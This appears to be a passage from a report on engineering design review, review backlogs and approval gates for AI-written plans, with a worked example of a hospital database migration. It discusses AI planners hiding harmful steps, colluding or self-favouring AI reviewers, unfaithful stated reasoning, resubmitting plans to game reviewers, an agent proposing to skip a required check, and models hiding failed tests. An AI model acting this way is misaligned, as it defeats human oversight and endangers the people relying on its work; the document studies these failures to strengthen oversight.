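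The Navy took this risk with its Constellation-class frigate. It committed more than $3.4 billion to build six ships before completing the basic and functional design. In November 2025, after years of delay, it stopped work on four of them, and it is still deciding what the other two will be able to do. GAO's criticism that the Navy built too soon is consistent with its recommendation of iterative development, because a ship is too expensive to treat as a prototype. The cycles of design and testing have to happen mostly in simulations and with separate parts.

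The Army made nearly 10,000 augmented-reality headsets for soldiers in two versions that did not meet their needs. It will store the headsets, though it may use some for testing. A headset suits iterative development because soldiers can try a few dozen and say what is wrong. The Army's mistake was to make thousands before the soldiers' feedback was favorable enough.

The Air Force's T-7 training jet is another case of concurrency. The Air Force approved production in April 2026, although most development testing will continue until April 2028. Pilots will get the aircraft sooner if the tests go well, but if the tests reveal a serious fault, the Air Force will have to modify aircraft it has already bought.

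These cases show how concurrency can waste money but not how often it does, because GAO picked the frigate and the headsets as examples of waste. Some overlap is reasonable when the remaining tests are unlikely to lead to hardware changes. A program can limit the damage by buying only a few units until the most important tests are complete.

### Combining the two methods

Building and testing works best when prototypes are cheap, failures hurt nobody, and the team can try again within weeks. It is also better for finding flaws that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. Review in advance is more valuable when a single failure could kill people or destroy something that cannot be replaced. Sometimes designers have little choice but to rely on review, as with US nuclear weapons, which have had no full test since 1992.

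Most large projects need both advance review and testing. Even SpaceX needs a license from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to launch Starship, a requirement meant to protect the public. After the first flight, the FAA required 63 corrective actions, including a stronger launch pad and additional reviews in the design process. SpaceX kept flying prototypes that might fail, but had to do more to ensure a failure wouldn't hurt anyone on the ground.

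A project can divide a single design in the same way. The engineers working on the thruster valve can build several versions and time them in a cold chamber without a board's permission, since the worst likely result is a broken valve. But a board should review how the spacecraft will respond to a valve that sticks open in flight before it launches, because the first real test could empty the fuel tank. In that review, the board can use the results from the cold chamber instead of relying on a prediction that the valve will close in time.

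## When designs arrive faster than they can be checked

A team that builds and tests in short cycles may want a decision on a new version every few days. If AI tools also help engineers produce designs faster, more designs will wait for review, even if each is as good as before, and the pace of review will limit how fast the project can move.

### How a backlog forms

Suppose a review board can check an average of 10 designs a week. In a simple model of a queue, the average time from submission to decision, in weeks, is:

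1/(capacity − arrivals)

Capacity and arrivals are both measured in designs per week. In the model, designs arrive at random times, some take much longer to review than others, and the board reviews them in the order they arrive.

| Designs arriving each week | Average time to a decision | Average number with the board |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 weeks | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 weeks | 4 |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks | 19 |
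| 12 | Keeps growing | Grows by 2 a week |

Going from 8 designs a week to 9.5 adds less than 20% to the work but makes the average wait four times as long. A board with almost no spare time takes weeks to catch up after a busy week, and it can't use a quiet week to work ahead on designs that don't exist yet. At 12 designs a week, it never catches up. After a year, more than 100 designs are waiting, and a new one waits over ten weeks.

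The exact numbers depend on the assumptions. If every review took the same time, the average at 9.5 arrivals would be about one week instead of two, though it would still rise steeply near the limit.

Designs that the board sends back also use up capacity. If the board returns a fifth of what it reviews, each design needs 1.25 reviews on average, so eight new designs a week require ten reviews. Ten is the most the board can do in a week, so the backlog starts to grow even though fewer than ten new designs are arriving. A tired board can stop the backlog from growing by returning fewer designs.

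### Faster and shallower reviews

Reviewers can also keep up by spending less time on each design. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) measured how review speed affects the share of defects found, using two datasets of 371 and 246 programs from the Personal Software Process, in which programmers review their own work and record their time and mistakes. Slower reviews removed a larger share of the defects, even after the researchers accounted for programmers' ability. At 200 lines an hour or slower, reviews found nearly two thirds of the defects in designs and more than half of those in code.

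At 200 lines an hour, a 4,000-line program takes 20 hours to read. A reviewer with ten hours has to read twice as fast or skip half of it. The programs in the study were small, and people were checking their own work, so 200 lines an hour is not a safe speed for an outsider reading flight software. The finding that people miss more defects when they read faster is more likely to apply there.

The loss can be hard to see in a board's records. Suppose each design has five flaws, and reviewers find 60% of them at 10 designs a week but only 30% at 20. The board finds 30 flaws a week at either rate, so at the faster one it appears to have doubled its output without finding any less. But it now misses 70 flaws a week instead of 20.

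### More papers than moderators can handle

arXiv is a website where researchers post papers before journals have reviewed them. Volunteer moderators screen the submissions, which is much quicker than a design review. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and the latter generated almost 9,000 support tickets. On October 1, 2026, it limited each submitter to two papers a month, with no more than three active at once. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of people who write with AI.

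Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said a fairly small share of authors were submitting many poor papers and taking up much of the moderators' time. Gault (2026) reports that this could delay good papers by days or weeks. arXiv also complained about researchers splitting one study into several articles.

Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. Submissions had grown by an average of nearly 3% a month over the previous two years. The cap may have slowed growth, but one month of data is too little to tell.

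A cap on each submitter doesn't limit the number of submitters or count co-authors, so large teams can take turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) expects. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv has tied the amount of science published each month to moderators' time, and points out that rejected papers count toward an author's limit of two. The objection is fair when it comes to researchers who use AI to do good work quickly. But without the cap, they would have waited in the same queue as everyone else unless arXiv had more moderators or better tools.

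arXiv has tried other measures too. It asks computer scientists to prove that a review article has passed peer review elsewhere before they post it, as The Decoder reported, which moves the work to journals that may be just as short of reviewers. In May 2026 it announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain clear signs of unchecked AI output, such as references to works that don't exist. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on this scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

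### Who reviews code that AI writes

Programmers usually propose a change to shared software in a "pull request", which the project's maintainers can merge or reject. AI agents now write many of these, and researchers have begun to measure what happens to them.

Properly reviewing agent-written code seems to take more work than reviewing code written by people. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. If each round takes the same time, a board that could check 10 human designs a week could check only about nine AI designs. If eight designs arrived each week, the average wait would double to about a week.

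Projects also reject many of the changes that coding agents propose. *VeeReview* (2026) cites a 46% rejection rate for fixes proposed by agents. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which projects merged fewer pull requests made with the coding agent Claude Code than those the same developers wrote without it in the same projects. Because the developers were the same, the gap can't be explained by weaker programmers using agents more, though developers may give agents different tasks. In another study, most rejected pull requests were duplicates, failed builds or tests, or were abandoned by reviewers. Abandoned requests may reflect the reviewers' workload more than the quality of the code.

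Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that projects merged agent-written pull requests several times faster than human ones and discussed them less. For 40% of the agents' requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked for it, compared with 22% for human requests. A developer who chose what the agent should build is poorly placed to notice that the choice was wrong.

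The trend is more encouraging. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' accepted requests had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human requests. However, another study found that individual reviewers became less careful with agents over time, approving more and commenting less. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that some of their results reverse if the developer who used the agent counts as an independent reviewer.

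None of these figures measures the defects left in the code after a project merges it. Fast approval could mean that the changes were simple and sound, or that reviewers didn't check them carefully. To find out which, researchers would need to follow similar changes by people and by agents for months and record the faults users encountered.

### Why some work is cheap to check

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts describing an internal AI model's work on 372 problems, and it withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Three in 722 is a very low rate, but it reflects only the errors found so far, and mathematicians can't read hundreds of research papers in a few weeks.

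About 45% of the papers came with code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains. The three withdrawn papers had no such code, but they all failed because of the same error, so this is weak evidence by itself that the code prevents mistakes. The better reason to trust Lean is that it rejects a whole proof, however long, if any step doesn't follow from the earlier ones.

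A few other kinds of work are as easy to check. If a programmer reconstructs the lost source code of an old program, a computer can compile it and compare the result with the original. If every byte matches, nobody needs to read the code to know that it does the same thing.

Lean can't check whether a proof answers the right question. As Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor write in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, the certificate establishes that a conclusion follows from the assumptions, but "does not say that the statement means what you think it means". In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on the social network Mathstodon, Xena counts 290 of OpenAI's theorems with Lean code and finds that for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main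 theorem in its code is one of the paper's lesser results. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a hurried reader could easily assume it did.

An earlier OpenAI release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, was easier to check because it came with Lean proofs throughout. The company said that finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total. A file lists the main results and where to find each one in the code. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a reader can check whether the code proves the results stated in the papers by reading 12 statements instead of 249 pages.

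In engineering, the hard part is usually stating correctly what needs to be proved. A proof checker could confirm that the thruster software always closes the valve within 50 milliseconds of a command, but not that 50 milliseconds is the right limit or that the model of the valve matches how the real one behaves in the cold.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. These are first results, and the researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models. If the gap lasts, it will worsen the backlog where reviewers are already slowest, because the designs that need the most human judgment will also be the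 most likely to be wrong.

### Five ways to reduce the load

A project can hire more reviewers. If the board that received 12 designs a week could review 13 a week instead of 10, it would return each design in an average of one week. But people who can judge a spacecraft design take years to train, and AI reviewers help only if they find the flaws that matter. Most remedies therefore reduce the number of designs experts must read or the time they need for each.

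| Remedy | Main benefit | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Limit submissions | Works at once and needs no judgment of quality | Good designs wait too, and teams submit under other names |
| Select by risk | Experts spend their time where failure would be worst | Nobody examines a dangerous design that looks routine |
| Review a random sample | Gives an honest estimate of overall quality | Most flawed designs go through |
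| Run automatic checks first | Removes obvious faults cheaply | Authors learn to pass the checks, and reviewers trust them too much |
| Require evidence that is cheap to check | Moves work from reviewers to authors | The evidence supports a different claim from the one that matters |

Choosing what to review by risk is already normal practice. NASA selects projects for IV&V this way, and the reactor committee now focuses on novel issues. This approach depends on someone recognizing the risk before the detailed review, but the designers are often the ones who describe a part as routine, and they may be sincerely mistaken.

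A sample is a poor way to catch a particular flaw. Even if 27 of 300 designs had serious flaws, a random sample of 30 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. But a project can combine the two methods by sampling the designs it rated low-risk. If reviewers find a serious flaw in the sample, the ratings are unreliable and the project should review more of those designs.

Automatic checks can greatly shorten the queue. If they turn away four of the 12 designs that arrive each week, the board receives eight and returns each one in half a week on average. But an AI system can easily make many attempts, which raises the chance that a bad design passes. If a check wrongly passes one bad design in 100, a system that submits 100 different bad designs has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A project can guard against this by recording every attempt, so that a reviewer can see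 whether a design passed on the first attempt or the hundredth.

Requiring evidence is the most promising of the five when an author can supply something that a reviewer can confirm in minutes. Authors can also find many of their own mistakes before others review the design. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016) reports that, in data from programming courses, developers' reviews of their own designs found 53% of the defects they had introduced during design. It argues that these reviews save at least as much time later as they take.

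However, producing evidence in a hurry can do harm. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, experts in computer-checked proof who are generally optimistic about AI, warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that a badly managed rush to translate all of mathematics into code would probably do lasting damage. Other people build on such work, so a poor definition can affect everything that uses it.

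An engineering project has a similar problem with its evidence standards. A board could require each thruster valve design to come with a timing record from a worn valve tested in a cold chamber, and then check each new design in a few minutes. But if the standard's time limit is wrong, every valve that meets it may be too slow, so the board should use some of the time it saves to check the limit.

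## Approving plans written by AI systems

An AI system can write a plan in minutes that takes people or machines days to carry out, and some steps may be impossible to undo. A plan gate is a review that such a plan must pass before anyone or anything acts on it. Engineering reviews are a good starting point for a plan gate, but they developed around human designers, who work slowly and rarely have all the same blind spots as their reviewers.

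### Separating planners, critics and executors

In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Eric Drexler of the University of Oxford argued against giving consequential tasks to a single AI agent that both plans and acts. Instead, several models would each propose a plan. People would choose one with the help of varied critics, and separate systems would carry it out in small steps, with a budget and a schedule. Other systems would monitor the results so that people could revise the plan.

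A single agent may form its plan internally, where nobody can read it. If a second system has to carry out the plan, the first must write it down, and people can then usually read it too. Drexler suggests that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection.

A model can also produce ten plans, and people lose almost nothing by discarding nine, whereas the engineers behind a rejected spacecraft design may have spent two years on it. A system that carries out one bounded task has limited time and money with which to do harm. Drexler therefore expects separate roles to make imperfect safety training more effective and failures less catastrophic. He recommends the approach for work like building a factory or developing a drug, but not for driving a car, which requires fast decisions.

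Critics doubt that dividing the work makes it safe. A model that can plan a very difficult task may be capable enough to hide a harmful step in the plan, in which case dividing the work only moves the danger to the planner. In an online exchange, Drexler argued that adding more AI systems makes it harder for them to conspire, especially if developers deliberately make them different. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of collusion, but two systems can overlook the same flaw without conspiring, and an AI reviewer less capable than the planner may not understand what a step would do.

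The proposal also describes roles rather than the systems that fill them, and Drexler notes that large models could in principle perform any or all of the roles. An organization could use one model as both planner and critic and still say it had separated the two roles. Drexler's call for diverse critics suggests that he would not recommend using one model for both.

Drexler was writing when most language models answered a prompt and stopped. Coding agents now plan, act and change their plans in one continuous process, and much of their usefulness comes from reacting to what they find. Stopping them for approval at every step would lose that advantage, so requiring approval makes most sense for plans whose mistakes would be serious or permanent.

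### A gate for moving a hospital's records

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to write a plan for moving the records of 400,000 patients to a new database over a weekend.

Before the planner starts, doctors, pharmacists and database staff write the requirements. Every record must arrive complete and attached to the right patient. Staff must be able to read allergies and current medicines throughout the move. The hospital must be able to return to the old database within 30 minutes. If the planner wrote these requirements, it could leave out whatever its plan failed to do.

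The gate also has entrance criteria. The hospital must have a backup that it has restored at least once, and the planner must list its assumptions and supply the results of a rehearsal on a copy of the data. If any of these is missing, the reviewers don't start.

The planner traces each step to a requirement and a test:

| Requirement | Step in the plan | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Every record arrives complete, with the right patient | Copy all fields, matched by patient number | Compare every field in the two databases |
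| Staff can read allergies and medicines throughout | Keep the old database open for reading | Nurses look up patients during the rehearsal |
| The hospital can return to the old database within 30 minutes | Send new entries to both databases for a week | Timed return during the rehearsal |
| None | Delete duplicate patients | Count the patients afterward |

The step in the last row is an orphan, like the thruster timer. The planner may have added it because fewer records copy faster. But two records with the same name and date of birth may belong to different patients. Deleting one would then destroy a patient's medical history, so the hospital removes the step.

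The plan has a second flaw that the table doesn't show. In the old database, a blank allergy field means that nobody has asked the patient about allergies. The new database displays a blank as "no known allergies". The plan passes verification because the planner's test compares every field and they all match, but it fails validation because a doctor could now give penicillin to someone who is allergic to it.

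The hospital uses several reviewers to look for flaws like this. An AI model from a different developer gets the requirements and the manuals for both databases, and lists what could go wrong before it gets the planner's explanation. A database administrator checks the technical steps. A pharmacist looks up real patients in the rehearsal copy and asks why someone with no recorded allergy history appears to have no allergies. The pharmacist has the best chance of catching the mistake, because both AI models may treat a blank as meaning the same thing in every database.

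The reviewers report to the head of clinical records, a named person with the authority to stop the move. AI reviewers can recommend approval but can't grant it. The head of records signs one specific version of the plan, along with an answer to each finding. The reviewer who raised the finding must accept the answer first.

A separate system then carries out the plan. Its account can read the old database and write to the new one, but can't delete anything or send records outside the hospital. The account expires on Sunday evening. The hospital's access controls enforce these limits, so they hold even if the system misreads its instructions.

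The approved version becomes the baseline. It allows small changes without a new review, such as repeating a failed batch up to three times. On Saturday night the copying runs at half the expected speed, and the system proposes skipping the field comparison to finish on time. That comparison is the test for the first requirement, so this change needs a new review. The reviewers on call look only at the changed step and the requirements it affects. If they can't agree by Sunday noon, the hospital switches back to the old database, a step it has already rehearsed. Without that option, the reviewers would be under heavy pressure to approve the change because stopping halfway would be worse.

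### How well AI reviewers catch mistakes

A hospital that needs many such reviews would like AI models to do most of them, because the models are fast and can read every line of a long plan. The main doubt is whether their mistakes differ enough from the planner's.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, random mistakes would match a third of the time. The overlap was greater between models that shared a developer or base model, and between more accurate models. Some of the overlap may come from wrong answers that are close to right and would tempt any good test-taker. Even so, a hospital that picks the two most accurate models it can find may be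 picking two that make many of the same mistakes.

The 60% measures how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong. It is different from r, which helps determine how often both are wrong in the formula for the chance that two reviewers both miss a flaw. A review can depend on both figures. Suppose the planner and the AI reviewer each work out the meaning of 1,000 database fields, and each gets 20% wrong. The second row of the table uses an r of 0.26, the value measured between human code readers in the railway signaling experiment. The figures for the near copy are invented.

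| Second model | Fields both get wrong | Fields with the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, with random mistakes (r = 0, 33% match) | 40 | 13 |
| Some overlap (r = 0.26, 60% match) | 82 | 49 |
| Near copy of the planner (r = 0.9, 95% match) | 184 | 175 |

If the two models give different answers, a person knows to check the field, even if both are wrong. The dangerous fields are those in the last column, where the models agree on a mistake. A reviewer with some overlap still exposes 151 of the planner's 200 errors, while a near copy exposes only 25. Someone would also have to check the fields that the planner got right and the reviewer got wrong, which adds 118 false alarms in the second row.

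An AI reviewer may also be too generous. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) had language models grade other models' answers. One judge, Google's Gemma 2, graded about 8,700 answers from each of 38 models. The judges tended to give higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. A reviewer that makes the same kinds of mistakes as the planner could therefore miss the blank allergy fields and also rate the plan highly.

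Models can also favor their own work. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had language models summarize news articles and then judge the summaries. The models rated their own summaries higher than those by other models or people, even though human annotators considered them equally good. If the hospital's database administrator wrote a rival plan, the planner would be a poor choice to compare the two.

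AI reviewers can still be useful. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes a model that OpenAI trained to criticize code written by ChatGPT. For naturally occurring mistakes in ChatGPT's code, people preferred the model's criticisms to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. The model also caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

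The experiment still supports giving human reviewers AI help, although both the models and the task have changed since 2024 and a bug in a short program is easier to confirm than a flaw in a plan. The benefit of that help depends on people continuing to check, and some code reviewers have become less careful as they got used to agents. The hospital could occasionally plant a known flaw in a rehearsal plan to find out whether its reviewers are still paying attention.

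### Stated reasons and repeated attempts

An AI planner can explain every step, but its explanation may not describe how it reached the plan. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's mentioned it 39% of the time. Newer models may do better or worse, but a reviewer can't assume that a detailed, sensible explanation is complete.

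Human designers have the same problem to a lesser degree, since they can also tidy up their reasons afterward. But a review board can question a designer about a decision and ask colleagues who were present when it was made. A model asked why it chose to delete duplicates may generate a new explanation.

The reviewers should therefore treat each reason as a claim to check. If the planner writes that deleting duplicates is safe because each patient has a unique number, the database administrator can search for patients who share one. The search is useful whether or not this was the real reason for the step. Written reasoning can still be evidence against a plan. If it contains an intention to avoid a check, the hospital should stop the plan and investigate, though finding no such passage proves little.

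An AI system that can submit a plan many times may learn what reviewers accept without making the plan better. The hospital should keep every rejected version, show the reviewers what changed, and limit how many times the system can submit a plan before a person takes over.

NASA can judge a contractor partly by its earlier spacecraft, but a developer may replace an AI model within months. If a model has planned 50 successful database moves, the hospital has some reason to trust it. Its successor may make different mistakes, so the hospital should review the new version's first plans more closely.

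### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

A hospital can't see how a developer trained an AI planner, or whether the developer has caught the model hiding mistakes. In fall 2026, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators examine these questions from inside the companies. The evaluators review companies and models, not individual plans.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before its release is too late. A model can already do harm while the company uses it internally, and the risk also depends on how well the company monitors the model. Apollo's example is an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, which arose much earlier in development than pre-release testing. The argument resembles the one for holding a preliminary design review (PDR)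 instead of waiting to review the finished spacecraft.

The table compares the terms of three arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and approved employees | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many past transcripts |
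| Publication | METR publishes its findings, with no company veto | Two public reports | A public report, without results on unreleased models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within set categories, and decides what falls in them | OpenAI can request it for confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request it for non-public information |
| What evaluators may disclose about the limits | Whether findings depend on redacted material | How redactions affect the conclusions | Which access requests OpenAI refused, and how restrictions affected the conclusions |

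METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has the widest access of the three. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the redaction terms, which let Anthropic interpret its own categories.

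METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early report of this kind, shows what those terms can mean in practice. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR disclosed the redactions and gave general descriptions of some of the missing evidence, so readers know what they have to take on trust.

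On December 4, the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted report in confidence, after the company had declined an earlier request (Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Byrne accepts that there is a case for keeping commercial secrets from the public, but argues that this doesn't justify withholding them from a committee that can keep them confidential. Similarly, the US weapons laboratories' yearly assessments are secret, but Congress receives them.

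OpenAI gives its assessors narrower access. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

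Under another restriction, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumors, but it also lets OpenAI block an accurate account that Apollo can't prove. Apollo may still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

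Of the other two assessors, METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which uses rewards to train a model, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work.

None of these evaluators has full managerial independence as IEEE 1012 defines it, because the companies control access. OpenAI decides whether Transluce can see more than the agreement allows. Transluce has some financial independence because it accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. It can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its full report.

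Before the Anthropic arrangement began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff, no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and close personal ties to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared building that hosts some of them. These ties are a weakness, but METR's published account of the redactions is some evidence that it can still embarrass Anthropic. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

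The hospital could learn from a good report that a model sometimes hides failed tests, which would be a reason to run the tests on a separate system. It would still not know from the report what a blank allergy field means. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warned that evaluators who test only a model may miss the effect of the software around it, EconoTimes reported. The hospital therefore still has to test the complete system that will work with its records.

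### Which engineering practices carry over

Most of the practices apply to AI-written plans in some form, but several relied on limits that human designers have and AI systems don't.

| Engineering practice | Judgment | What it means for a plan gate |
|---|---|---|
| Written requirements | Carries over | People affected by the plan write them before the planner starts |
| Entrance criteria | Carries over | Software can check many of them automatically |
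| A named person who decides | Carries over | AI reviewers advise but don't approve |
| Findings stay open until the reviewer accepts the answer | Carries over | The planner can't close a finding about its own plan |
| Trace tables | Needs change | Reviewers run a sample of the tests, because a planner can easily fill every cell |
| Recorded reasons | Needs change | Reviewers check each reason as a claim, not as a true account of the decision |
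| Independent reviewers | Needs change | A second team isn't enough if it uses the same model, data and assumptions |
| Formal change control | Needs change | Software blocks unapproved changes, and reviewers are on call |
| Trust based on past work | Needs change | A new version of the model has to earn it again |
| Long preparation for a few large reviews | Fails for most plans | Reviews have to take hours or days, and only risky plans get a full one |
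| Finished documents as a sign of readiness | Fails | A planner can complete every document without doing the analysis |

Finished documents are the sign of readiness that most clearly fails when an AI system writes the plan. Missing drawings can be a sign of trouble to a review board because engineers can't easily finish a drawing while the part is still changing. But an AI planner can write 200 consistent pages about a database it has misunderstood, so reviewers should give more weight to a successful rehearsal than to a complete plan.

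The time spent reviewing a plan should depend on what the plan could damage and how easily people could reverse its effects. NASA's review boards start receiving data months before a review. That would be unreasonable for a plan that takes a weekend to carry out, but a plan to change how a power grid or a chemical plant operates might deserve weeks of review even if a model wrote it in an hour.

Independence is the hardest practice to adapt. The hospital can buy a second model from another company in an afternoon, but it can't easily find out how often the two models make the same mistakes on the kind of plan it uses. It could start by giving both models old plans with known flaws and recording which flaws each model misses. Until it has those results, the pharmacist is probably a better second reviewer than another AI model.
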